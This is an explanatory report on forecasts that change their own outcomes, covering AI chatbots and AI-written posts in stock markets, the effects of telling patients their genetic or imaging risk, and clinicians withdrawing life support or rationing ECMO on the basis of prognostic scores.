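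This is reassuring about bubbles in which people buy because others are buying. But in the experiment, each AI trader got its own clue, while investors who consult the same chatbot may all get the same one. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave that problem aside.

One of their variations does show how a shared mistake could arise. The models did well when a green clue meant that the asset was probably valuable and a red one meant that it probably wasn't. When the researchers swapped the colours, the models rarely made the rational choice, apparently because they had all learned the same association from human writing. Four different models, each trading alone, could therefore have pushed a price in the same wrong direction.

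### AI-written posts and the market's mood

Investors also read AI-written text without asking for it. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares Seeking Alpha, where editors review investment articles before publication, with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets and memes. The study uses detection software to estimate which posts AI wrote.

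Shares gained about 0.35 percent in the week after highly optimistic AI-written articles about them appeared on Seeking Alpha. Readers' comments also became more alike after AI-written articles. This kind of agreement seems to help prices, since the shares kept their gains.

On WallStreetBets, trading volume and volatility were higher after AI-written posts, and the odds of an extreme price jump in the following week were 44 percent higher than average. But Hirshleifer and colleagues found that people used AI more after a surge in retail buying, so excitement about a stock could have caused both the posts and the jumps. The two sites also have different kinds of users, so the comparison can't show that editors make AI-written advice safe.

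A Chinese study has the same difficulty separating cause from effect. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million questions about shares from the first half of 2024. When the chatbot's answers about a share were more positive, its abnormal return that day tended to be higher. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, says in CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* that the chatbot mostly reflects the market's existing mood, although people who act on its answers might push the price up further. The link was stronger when users gave an answer a thumbs-up, but they may have done so because the share had already gone up.

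### How to test a single recommendation

An outage stops investors from using a chatbot for anything, including summarising company reports and checking calculations. Researchers can therefore use an outage to measure the effect of access to the chatbot, but that effect could be the same whether the chatbot had been recommending Nvidia or warning against it.

Measuring the effect of a recommendation requires a record of what the chatbot recommended, to whom and when, and of the trades those people made. Baldinger has such data, and the platform's change of instructions altered the advice for reasons unrelated to company news. This is enough to study what people buy but not the effect on prices, because one platform's customers are too few to move prices noticeably, and everyone faces the same price whether or not they saw the advice.

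A chatbot company could get around this by randomising over shares instead of investors. It would pair similar shares and randomly choose one in each pair for its chatbot to mention first whenever both suit a customer equally well. If a share's daily abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points, about 250 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average first-day effect of half a percentage point. The company would have to use shares in small companies, where its customers' orders are large enough to move the price, and it would risk making those customers overpay.

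Testing whether an effect of half a point remained after 50 trading days would take about 12,000 pairs. The initial set of 4,201 American stocks makes about 2,100 pairs, so the company would have to run the experiment on all of them about six times.

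## What happens when patients are told their risk?

Patients who learn that they have a high risk of disease usually make little change to their diet or exercise, but more of them may start taking medication. Any of these changes makes the warning self-defeating by lowering the risk. A warning can also be self-fulfilling if the patient's expectations affect how they feel or perform. Short laboratory experiments have shown this for exercise and appetite, but not for disease.

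A risk that a patient knows about can affect what happens next by three routes:

- disclosed risk → habits → illness
- disclosed risk → treatment → illness
- disclosed risk → expectation → symptoms or performance

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives a drastic example of the treatment route. A woman learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and has both breasts removed, leaving little breast tissue in which the cancer could develop. Expectation can instead make a warning come true, without anyone deciding to do anything.

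Some trials of risk disclosure record only what patients intend to do, while others measure behaviour, blood values or illness. An effect on one of these may not carry over to the next. People often intend to lose weight and don't, and a patient whose cholesterol falls may still have a heart attack.

### Do people change their habits?

Companies that sell DNA tests have encouraged the hope that customers who learn their genetic risks will look after themselves better. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, pooled 18 trials that gave some adults a DNA-based estimate of their risk and gave others a different kind of estimate or none. The main results were:

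| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect of the DNA estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.08 |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.20 to 0.11 |

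An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If 10 percent of smokers would have quit anyway, an odds ratio of 0.92 means that about 9.3 percent quit after learning their genetic risk, with a confidence interval of 6.5 to 13 percent. Diet came closest to showing an effect, with an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Participants themselves reported all of the diet results and most of the smoking and exercise results. People who have just had a health warning have a reason to exaggerate how well they are eating, so self-reports are more likely to create a false effect than to hide a real one, which makes the lack of an effect fairly believable. But the trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Hollands and colleagues judged only four of the 18 to have a low risk of bias. In one trial with a moderately good result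 for smoking, only the people who learned their genetic result got telephone counselling.

One trial in the review, *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, did measure exercise with a monitor. The researchers gave 569 healthy middle-aged adults in England lifestyle advice, either alone or with an estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes. After eight weeks, people told their genetic risk had increased their activity by 0.85 kilojoules per kilogram of body weight per day more than those given only the advice, with a confidence interval from −2.07 to 3.77. The interval excludes a difference of 4.1, which the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

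The INFORM trial had a similar result for heart disease. *Factors Associated With Engagement With a Web-Based Lifestyle Intervention* describes how 956 English blood donors received either nothing, online lifestyle advice, or the advice with an estimate of their ten-year risk. The estimate, which included genetic information for some donors, came with a "heart age", the age at which somebody with healthy risk factors would have the same risk. Silarova, Sharp and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of communicating phenotypic and genetic risk of coronary heart disease*, found that the estimate made no important difference to objectively measured physical activity, with or without genetic information.

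*Paving the way to better population health through personalised nutrition* describes a study of more than 1,900 employees of health and technology companies who bought a genetic test at a discount. About six months later, they were eating as much fat as before and exercising no more. The study had no comparison group, but the result is still discouraging because people who pay for a test might be keener than others to act on it.

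People's intentions are easier to change than their behavior. In *Genetic Susceptibility Testing and Readiness to Control Weight*, Meisel, Beeken and colleagues (2014) gave university students weight-control advice, with or without the result of a test for an obesity gene. Those who received the result were more likely to be thinking about controlling their weight. However, thinking about weight control doesn't by itself lead to weight loss, and only 279 of the 1,016 students completed the follow-up.

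### Showing people their arteries

Patients may find a picture of their own arteries more persuasive than a percentage. In the Swedish VIPVIZA trial, 3,532 people aged 40, 50 or 60 had an ultrasound scan of their neck arteries. Half of them then received a picture of their results by post. A gauge from green to red showed whether their arteries looked young or old for their age, and a green or red dot for each side of the neck showed whether the artery contained plaque, the fatty deposits that can lead to a heart attack or stroke. A nurse phoned a few weeks later to talk about healthier habits, and each participant's doctor received the same picture. The other half did not see their results.

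*Effect of pictorial-based information about atherosclerosis on adherence to lifestyle recommendations* (Wennstig, Själander and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups' habits three years later, using a 4-to-12 index of exercise, smoking, alcohol and diet. The index improved for 40.7 percent of the people who saw their pictures and 35.8 percent of those who didn't. The average gains were 0.25 and 0.09 points, so the pictures had a small effect at best. Participants reported their own habits and knew which group they were in.

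The analysis covers only 1,817 people, but the missing data are less of a problem than they seem. More than half of the missing people were left out because the researchers added the diet questionnaire to the three-year visits only about a year after those visits began. That delay is unlikely to have had much to do with whose habits improved.

The trial's other results are more impressive. Wennstig and colleagues report that, in earlier analyses, people who had seen their pictures had better cardiovascular risk scores after one and three years, thinner artery walls, and more prescriptions for cholesterol-lowering drugs, which they also took more reliably. The drugs may therefore account for more of the benefit than diet or exercise. It is also unclear how much the picture itself helped, since the same people got a call from a nurse and had a better-informed doctor.

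After three years the researchers had to show the control group their pictures too, because the trial's ethical approval did not let them withhold the results any longer. Norberg, Wennberg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation after delayed and repeated intervention in the VIPVIZA-extended randomized controlled trial*, report that the difference in risk scores had disappeared by year six. LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, had fallen in both groups, to averages of 2.9 and 2.8 mmol/L.

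Norberg and colleagues plausibly conclude that the late pictures worked about as well as the early ones. But by then both groups had seen the pictures, so the groups might also have converged because the early pictures' effect wore off while statins became more common in both. About a quarter of the participants had also dropped out.

Ultrasound suited this part of Sweden because many people there live 150 to 450 kilometres from the nearest CT scanner, which a coronary calcium scan requires. AI may make ultrasound even easier to offer. *AI-Assisted Carotid Ultrasound for Nonexpert Use in Primary Care Cardiovascular Prevention* describes the development of a system to help clinic staff who are not ultrasound experts make the scans, but it does not test whether patients respond to them.

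### Do people start treatment?

The clearest effect of a disclosed risk on treatment comes from the MI-GENES trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The 203 participants had a ten-year risk of coronary heart disease between 5 and 20 percent and were not taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Half of them, chosen at random, received a conventional risk estimate. The others received an estimate that also took account of 28 genetic variants. Everybody discussed the number with a genetic counsellor and then saw a doctor to decide whether to take a statin. Six months later, the results were:

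| What participants had learned | Taking a statin | Average LDL cholesterol (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate only | 21.9% | 105.9 |
| Estimate with average or low genetic risk | 28.6% | 100.9 |
| Estimate with high genetic risk | 49.1% | 92.3 |

Neither diet nor exercise differed significantly between the people who received genetic information and those who didn't. When the researchers adjusted for statin use, the difference in cholesterol disappeared, which suggests that the genetic estimates lowered cholesterol mainly through statins. This isn't proof, because statins were not assigned at random. The doctors also saw the genetic estimates, so some of the extra prescriptions may reflect their judgement more than their patients' wishes.

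Naderian, Hamed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of disclosing a polygenic risk score for coronary heart disease*, followed the same people for about ten years. Theirs is the only trial described here that measured illness. Nine of the 100 people with conventional estimates had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event, as did two of the 103 who had learned their genetic risk. A cardiologist made the final decision on each case without knowing the patient's group.

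This difference is too large for statins to explain. *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease* reports that statins cut the risk of heart disease by 46 percent in people with the highest genetic risk, and by less in everyone else. Learning the genetic estimates raised the proportion of participants on statins from 22 to 39 percent. Even if statins cut the risk by 46 percent in every participant, that increase would prevent only about one of the nine events. It would prevent somewhat more if the extra statins went to the participants at greatest risk, but is unlikely to prevent seven. After four years, statin use was also similar again in the two groups.

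Naderian and colleagues suggest that other lifestyle changes might have contributed, but weight and blood pressure did not differ between the groups. Chance probably accounts for most of the gap. One more event among the people who knew their genetic risk would have made the result statistically insignificant. Six months into the trial, the control group had also received their genetic scores by post. The trial is good evidence that a genetic score leads more people to start statins, but weak evidence that it prevents heart attacks.

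A warning doesn't always lead people to seek medical care. Hollands and colleagues include a well-conducted trial of people who had not followed recommendations to be screened for bowel cancer. Learning their risk from a genetic and blood test made no difference to whether they went for screening. In MI-GENES, the patient was already seeing a doctor who could prescribe a statin, and that may matter more than how frightening the number is.

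Two more trials of genetic scores for coronary artery disease are under way at Massachusetts General Hospital. One, listed in FindATrial's *giving adults their genetic risk score for coronary artery disease*, will measure LDL cholesterol in 500 adults, half of whom will wait about a year for their genetic scores. The other, described in Tundra Space's *Polygenic Risk-based Detection of Subclinical Coronary Atherosclerosis and Change in Cardiovascular Health*, has 200 participants and should finish in May 2027. Neither is large or long enough to provide much evidence about heart attacks.

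### Placebo and nocebo effects

Patients' expectations about their own bodies can be self-fulfilling. A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from expecting to get better, and a nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm. For example, someone who reads that a tablet often causes headaches may get a headache even if the tablet is a sugar pill.

Mertens imagines a patient with heartburn from a hernia who feels better after taking a sugar pill. The hernia might have gone, or it might still be there but no longer bother the patient. When somebody feels worse after being told they are at high risk, it is similarly unclear whether the disease itself has changed or only how they feel. An expectation can easily change how tired a person feels, but it is much harder to see how it could cause a tumour.

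In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2018), Bradley Turnwald, Alia Crum and colleagues at Stanford tested whether being told a genetic result can itself affect people. They tested participants' genes, then told each one at random that they had either the "high-risk" or the "protected" version of a gene. One experiment, with 116 people, was about exercise capacity. The other, with 107, was about how full people felt after eating.

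In both experiments, people's bodies responded in line with the result they were given, whether or not it was true. In the exercise experiment, the result changed how long they could run, how hard the running felt, and their measured heart and lung function. In the eating experiment, it changed how full they said they felt and how their bodies responded to food. On some measures, the result they believed had a bigger effect than the gene they actually had.

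This is strong evidence of cause and effect because the message was randomised, so people with the same gene received different news. In most disclosure studies, the people who receive bad news also have the gene in question, so the gene itself could explain how they perform.

The experiments are less informative about everyday life. Participants did the tasks with their genetic results fresh in their minds, but someone who took a test two years ago may not think of it while exercising. Crum told Stanford News (2018) that genetic information can change a person's overall risk profile. That claim goes further than the experiments, which measured responses to exercise and food but not whether anyone became obese.

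Memory might be affected too. The ε4 version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance* (2014), Lineweaver and colleagues studied 144 healthy adults aged 52 to 89, about half of whom had learned which version they had, on average eight months earlier. In one test, participants listened to two short stories and tried to recall them half an hour later. These are the average scores out of 50 for the 114 people who took it:

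| | Did not know their result | Knew their result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ε4 | 24.3 | 20.6 | −3.7 |
| With ε4 | 28.1 | 17.7 | −10.4 |

Carriers who knew their result also rated their memory as worse than carriers who didn't know. This looks like a nocebo effect, but the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. Those who didn't know came mostly from other sources, and 15 of them had turned down the chance to find out. The researchers matched the groups for age, education and general mental ability, but the groups may still have differed in other ways.

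The scores of people without ε4 are a reason for caution. Those who had received the good news did 3.7 points worse than those who hadn't, although this difference could be chance. Good news should not harm anyone's memory, so the groups may have already differed. If the same difference applied to carriers, the bad news would account for 6.7 of the 10.4 points. In a test of visual memory, carriers who knew their result were slightly better than those who didn't at redrawing a complicated figure. The study is consistent with a nocebo effect on memory, but it is much weaker evidence than the Stanford experiments.

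If the effect is real, it could lead to a wrong diagnosis, because doctors use memory tests to look for dementia. PsychiatryOnline (2014) quotes a warning that a patient who knows about a genetic risk may take the test more fatalistically and be wrongly diagnosed with dementia. The forecast would then seem to have come true. Lineweaver and colleagues recommend that anyone assessing an older person's memory consider what that person knows about their genes.

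### Does a high score make people give up?

Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will make a difference. People tend to see genetic diseases as harder to control, so a smoker who learns of a genetic risk of lung cancer might decide there is no point in quitting. The warning would then be self-fulfilling because the person kept smoking, whereas in a nocebo effect the expectation causes the harm directly.

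The trials give little support to this worry. In five of the smoking trials in Hollands and colleagues' review, smokers who learned that they had a high-risk gene had 1.26 times the odds of quitting of those who learned that they didn't (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.97). There may be no difference, but a large discouraging effect is unlikely. In Meisel and colleagues' trial, students who received a higher-risk result were more ready to control their weight than students who received no result. Naderian and colleagues reported that people who received genetic information in MI-GENES felt more in control of their health.

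Even learning about a risk of Alzheimer's disease did not seem to make people give up. In another trial in the review, 162 people with a family history of the disease received a risk estimate with or without their APOE result. Among those who learned their result, ε4 carriers had 2.6 times the odds that non-carriers had of reporting that they had started taking medication or vitamins to reduce their risk. Of the review's six comparisons between high-risk and low-risk results, only this one was statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Taking action also isn't always useful, since no pill was known to prevent the disease.

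*Impact of recognition of genetic information related to BMI*, a small trial from 2025, reports that 36 adults ate more fat and fast food after learning that they had a high genetic risk of obesity, but also exercised more. Their cholesterol was lower after three months. With so few people, chance could have produced any of these changes.

All these results are averages, so they are evidence against fatalism as the usual reaction, but they don't rule out that a minority of patients give up.

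The opposite worry is that people with a low score will take less care of their health. There was no sign of this in MI-GENES, where participants with average or low genetic risk were at least as likely to take a statin as those who weren't told their genetic risk. But all the participants had just talked to a counsellor about diet, exercise and smoking, and someone who reads a reassuring result alone at home might react differently.

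### Harm and the right to know

The case for telling patients their risk is strongest when they can do something about it. According to *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease*, statins lowered the risk of heart disease by 3.6 percentage points in the people with the highest genetic risk and by 1.3 points in everyone else. At those rates, doctors would need to treat about 28 people in the first group to prevent one case, and about 77 in the second. A patient deciding whether to take a statin every day for decades has good reason to want to know which group they are in.

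Fear of a nocebo effect is a poor reason to withhold patients' risk from them. The demonstrated harm is to performance in short tasks, whereas a patient who isn't told could miss years of useful treatment. Falsely telling everyone that they have protective genes might improve their running, but it would deprive the people at highest risk of a reason to take a statin. Doctors disagree about using placebos as treatment, and giving a false test result would be a more serious deception than giving a sugar pill.

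The balance is less clear for Alzheimer's disease. Patients might want to know their risk so that they can make plans, such as writing down what care they would accept if they could no longer decide. But when Lineweaver and colleagues published their study, some people argued that patients had little to gain from learning their risk of a disease that nobody could prevent. Finding out seems to cause less distress than one might expect. In an earlier trial that Lineweaver and colleagues describe, adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's and learned their APOE result were no more depressed or anxious over the following year than those who did not learn it.

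Some people would rather not know their risk. In Lineweaver and colleagues' study, 15 people declined their result, about one in six of those who could have had it. A right to know one's risk does not oblige anyone to find out, so the doctor should ask whether the patient wants to know before ordering the test. The doctor could reasonably mention in the same conversation that knowing the result might affect performance on memory tests, although saying so might itself lead the patient to expect that effect.

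Patients may also need practical advice to go with the number. Crum and Turnwald said their results meant that people who deliver DNA test results should take care over how they do it, not that the testing itself is good or bad. MI-GENES participants got a counsellor, an action plan and an appointment to discuss a specific drug, whereas someone who only sees the same percentage on a website gets none of these.

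The right to know also limits what researchers can find out. The VIPVIZA control group saw their pictures after three years, and the MI-GENES control group received their genetic scores after six months. This was fair to the participants, but heart disease can take decades to develop. Once the control group learn their results, a trial can only compare people who found out early with people who found out later.

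## What happens when clinicians act on a risk score?

A high risk score tends to be self-defeating if clinicians respond with more treatment, and self-fulfilling if they withhold treatment that would have helped. The best evidence of self-fulfilling predictions comes from coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. Most of these patients would probably have died or lived with severe disability anyway, but some would have recovered.

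Suppose a score gives a group of intensive-care patients a 40 percent risk of dying, based on what happened to similar patients in the past. Extra treatment would lower their risk to 25 percent, and going without some of the usual treatment would raise it to 60 percent. Three hospitals use the same score:

| What clinicians do about a score of 40 percent | Deaths per 100 patients | How the score looks afterwards |
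|---|---|---|
| Treat patients as before | 40 | Accurate |
| Add treatment because the patients are in danger | 25 | Too high |
| Hold back treatment because it seems futile or is scarce | 60 | Too low |

The second hospital may decide that the score overstates risk and stop using it, although acting on it saved 15 lives per 100 patients. The third may raise its estimate to 60 percent, which makes treatment look even more futile.

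Doctors do limit treatment on the basis of forecasts. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on severe brain injury, cites several studies that found a strong link between limiting treatment and expecting the patient to die, for example when the doctor put the chance of survival below 10 percent. These patients may not get a ventilator, brain surgery or monitoring of pressure inside the skull. Any of these omissions could make death more likely, even if nobody has formally decided to let the patient die.

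### Withdrawing life support

After a cardiac arrest, doctors may restart the heart but the patient may not wake up, because the brain has gone too long without oxygen. Over the next few days they check reflexes, scan the brain for damage, record its electrical activity, and measure a protein that injured nerve cells release into the blood. If the results are bad, the doctors and the family may decide to turn off the ventilator and stop other life support. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70 percent of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing treatment.

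Becker (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, examined 87 patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. In a statistical model of the patients' outcomes that included withdrawal of support, no other variable had predictive value. Becker concluded that the level of medical support was the most important factor in the outcome.

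The model doesn't establish that, because withdrawal comes late in a chain:

- severity of the bleed → prognosis → withdrawal → death

Withdrawal almost always leads to death, so it would be the strongest predictor in the model even if all 23 patients had been certain to die anyway. Adjusting for it hides the effect of severity, just as adjusting for buy orders would hide the effect of a stock recommendation. Two simpler findings are more informative. Doctors who answered Becker's survey tended to be too pessimistic when given only the information available at admission, and nine of the 27 patients with both a deep coma and a very large bleed survived.

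Mertens describes brain monitors that automatically sort coma patients into those with a good, poor or uncertain outlook. Staff, and sometimes the family, can see the category before a neurologist has explained it. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors also limited treatment early on for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

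### Why these deaths cannot test the prognosis

As in the coma case described earlier, withdrawal removes the patients who could have proved a prognosis wrong. A South Korean hospital that rarely withdraws support provides an example of the mistakes this can hide. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, studied 130 comatose patients. Three to four days after the arrest, 52 of them lacked the normal eye reflexes, such as pupils that shrink in bright light. Six of the 52 were nevertheless doing well six months later. Now imagine a second hospital that has the same patients but withdraws support from all 52:

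| | Did well | Died or were severely disabled | Apparent accuracy of a poor prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support continued | 6 | 46 | 88% |
| Support withdrawn | 0 | 52 | 100% |

In the second hospital's records, missing eye reflexes look like a perfect sign of a hopeless case.

Doctors also learn from one-sided experience. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* that doctors improve their judgement by seeing what happens to their patients, and that a death after life support is withdrawn always seems to confirm a pessimistic prognosis.

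Elmer and colleagues also calculated the range of recovery rates that would be consistent with the records alone. Of 2,391 comatose patients at a hospital in Pittsburgh, 620 woke up and went home or to further care, while 340 remained unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The remaining 1,431 died after doctors withdrew support, from organ failure, or from another cardiac arrest. Doctors may have limited treatment for some patients in the last two groups too. With full treatment, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 26 percent, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86 percent, if all of them could have.

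### How many might have recovered?

Studying similar patients whose treatment continued can narrow the range. Between 2007 and 2009, 4,265 adults in a large North American trial reached hospital after a cardiac arrest and survived for at least an hour. Doctors withdrew support from 919 of them within about three days because of a poor neurological prognosis, and all 919 died. Researchers matched almost all of these patients with others of similar age, medical history and type of cardiac arrest who had not had such an early withdrawal. Of these comparison patients, 25 percent left hospital alive, and 16 percent recovered at least well enough to walk unaided. If the same rates applied across the United States, early withdrawal would account for about 2,300 deaths a year, nearly 1,500 of them among people who might have recovered that well.

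These estimates could be too high or too low. The matching did not account for reflexes, brain scans or brain activity, which doctors use to judge a coma. The patients who died after early withdrawal probably had worse results on these tests, so fewer than 25 percent of them might have survived. But doctors later withdrew support from some of the matched patients too, and a few of those might have lived if support had continued.

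Local habits also seem to affect early withdrawal. Between two hospitals picked at random, the odds of it were typically about 60 percent higher at one than at the other, and adjusting for the hospitals' mix of patients hardly changed this. A patient's chances may therefore depend partly on which hospital they are taken to.

Elmer and colleagues took a different approach and asked experts. They presented each of the 1,431 uncertain deaths in Pittsburgh to at least three of 38 specialists, who estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued:

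| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | Every expert thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

The study's headline figure of 64 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes every patient to whom even one expert gave at least a 1 percent chance of recovery. Asking more experts could raise the figure but not lower it. The median estimate was below 1 percent. It is also unclear how accurate the estimates are. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had in fact recovered, and the experts gave each of them a chance above 25 percent, so they can recognise a promising case. But nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died. The experts knew that those patients had died, and their own experience came from hospitals where withdrawal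 is common.

The timing of life-support withdrawals is more worrying than the experts' estimates. In Pittsburgh, a quarter of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, but half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake up.

Estimates for severe head injuries are somewhat more hopeful. Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, matched 80 people who had died after withdrawal with similar patients who stayed on treatment. Of the 56 matched patients with a six-month follow-up, 31 had died. More than 30 percent of the survivors, or about one in seven of all 56, had regained at least partial independence. None of the patients most likely to have had support withdrawn had recovered to that level by six months, though some had by twelve.

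In January 2026, UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, announced a higher estimate from an analysis of more than 500 patients with severe head injuries. More than one in three patients might have become partly independent if doctors had not withdrawn care. The longer, two-year follow-up could explain some of the difference, because nearly one in four survivors regained partial independence only after the first six months. Like the other matched comparisons, this one can't fully account for what doctors and families saw at the bedside.

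UPMC also notes that researchers developed IMPACT, a common risk calculator for head injuries, to help design clinical trials. Trial designers need a score that is right on average over hundreds of patients, but a family deciding about one person needs to know how far off the score could be for that person.

### Where doctors rarely withdraw support

The most direct way to test a poor prognosis is to keep treating the patients who receive it. South Korea comes close to doing this, because its hospitals seldom withdraw life-sustaining treatment after a cardiac arrest. The law has allowed withdrawal since 2018, but only under strict conditions.

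Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, used a Korean registry to test a European guideline. Under the guideline, a poor outcome is likely if a patient still unconscious after three days has at least two of six bad signs, such as missing eye reflexes or severe damage on a brain scan. Doctors had withdrawn life support from only 12 of the registry's 1,373 patients. Of the 660 who were still unconscious on the fourth day and met the study's other criteria, 108 were doing well at six months. None of those 108 had met the guideline's criteria for a likely poor outcome, but 58 percent of the patients who did badly had.

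That is reassuring for doctors who follow the guideline. Because only 108 patients recovered, the true error rate among patients who would do well could be as high as 3.4 percent, but even then only about one poor prognosis in 90 would be wrong. Single tests were less reliable. Brain swelling on an early CT scan wrongly indicated a poor outcome in nine of the 99 patients who had the scan and did well. Park and colleagues likewise found that relying on eye reflexes alone led to six mistakes, and that using any combination of bad signs avoided them.

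Under the guideline, about 340 of the 660 patients did not receive a poor prognosis, and nearly a third of them did well. Withdrawing support just because somebody is still unconscious on the fourth day would therefore be a serious mistake. The results don't show how well anyone can predict outcomes earlier than that, since Youn and colleagues left out patients who died in the first three days. A prediction can also fulfil itself without withdrawal of support because, as Elmer and colleagues note, doctors may treat a patient less intensively if they think the patient has little chance.

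Some comatose patients take more than 72 hours to wake after cardiac arrest. Kim, Oh and Lim (2026), in *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, followed 213 people at a Seoul hospital who could not obey commands 72 hours after their hearts restarted. Twenty later obeyed commands, half of them within 4.4 days of the restart, but a quarter only after more than eight. Of the 19 with a six-month follow-up, 14 were doing well. Most of the late wakers still had a corneal reflex (they blinked when something touched the eye), compared with a fifth of those who never woke. The study may have undercounted patients who could have woken late, because it counted patients as never waking if doctors withdrew support after the 72 hours.

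A score for brain haemorrhages also predicted too many deaths among patients who received full treatment. In a 2015 study by Morgenstern and colleagues, summarised by the University of Maryland School of Medicine, about 20 percent of 109 patients given full medical support died within 30 days, some 30 percentage points fewer than the score had predicted. Patients with higher scores still died more often, so the score ranked patients sensibly. Earlier withdrawals of treatment may have inflated its predictions, but the study also excluded patients who already had do-not-resuscitate orders, and they may have been sicker in ways the score doesn't measure.

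Doctors sometimes postpone withdrawing life-sustaining treatment for reasons unrelated to the prognosis. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, mentions patients who survived and recovered well after their doctors delayed withdrawal to arrange organ donation. These cases show that a confident prognosis can be wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because doctors don't usually publish case reports about patients who die as expected.

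Korean data can also help researchers build better forecasting models. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* describes a model trained only on patients who received full intensive care. The deaths in its training data therefore occurred despite treatment, not because doctors stopped it.

### The case for withdrawing support

Many of the poor prognoses were right, and continuing treatment can leave patients alive but unconscious. Of the 660 Korean patients who were unconscious on the fourth day, 451 had died by six months despite treatment, and 76 were in a coma or a vegetative state. About seven patients survived in that condition for every ten who did well, and many people would not want to take that risk.

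Some evidence also suggests that careful doctors rarely make mistakes. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that combines several tests and in most cases watches patients for at least seven days. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor results, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery. They may not have been typical of the patients whose support the hospital withdrew, but other hospitals could make the same kind of check whenever a family asks for treatment to continue.

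Withdrawing life support can be reasonable even when the prognosis is uncertain. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes*, an article on coma patients, accepts that letting someone die can be highly reasonable when doctors expect an extremely poor quality of life. Elmer and colleagues agree that families can rightly choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, for example because the treatment is hard to bear. Kim and colleagues add that keeping everyone on life support indefinitely would greatly strain families and hospitals.

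These are good reasons to withdraw support from some patients, but not to do it on the first or second day. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* reports that 64 to 88 percent of uncooled patients who eventually woke did so within 72 hours. If clinicians wait that long, many patients' outcomes become clear without any forecast. Waiting longer makes the most sense for patients with mixed results, since most late recoveries seem to occur among them. If a family declines a 2 percent chance of recovery, the hospital should not record the death as evidence that the chance was zero.

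### A survival cut-off for ECMO

A formula can create the same problem when treatment is scarce. An ECMO machine takes over for the lungs by adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. It requires a lot of staff and equipment and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might want to reserve it for patients who are likely to survive.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that does not offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. Its model, trained on patients from 2015 to 2020, predicts 9 percent for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses them ECMO from 2020 to 2025, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on data from those years, the prediction for this group falls to 0 percent, and the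 hospital continues to refuse them ECMO.

The first prediction might have been accurate. Suppose half of the earlier transplant patients had received ECMO, and 14 percent of those survived, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Average survival would be 9 percent. But the decision to use ECMO depends on the difference between 14 and 4 percent, which the model never estimated. If better machines later raised survival with ECMO to 30 percent, the hospital would not find out, because it would have stopped giving ECMO to the patients who could benefit.

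Balcarcel and colleagues trace the mistake to an assumption that the patients at highest risk have the least to gain. This is true of some, such as a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant. Others may be likely to die and still be much better off with ECMO. A hospital with too few machines has to refuse some patients, but it can't tell from a survival score alone whom ECMO would help most.

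### Alerts that bring more care

Most hospital alerts should have the opposite effect. In another hypothetical example, Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns staff when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The model then seems to have raised a false alarm, so staff may stop trusting an alert that is helping their patients.

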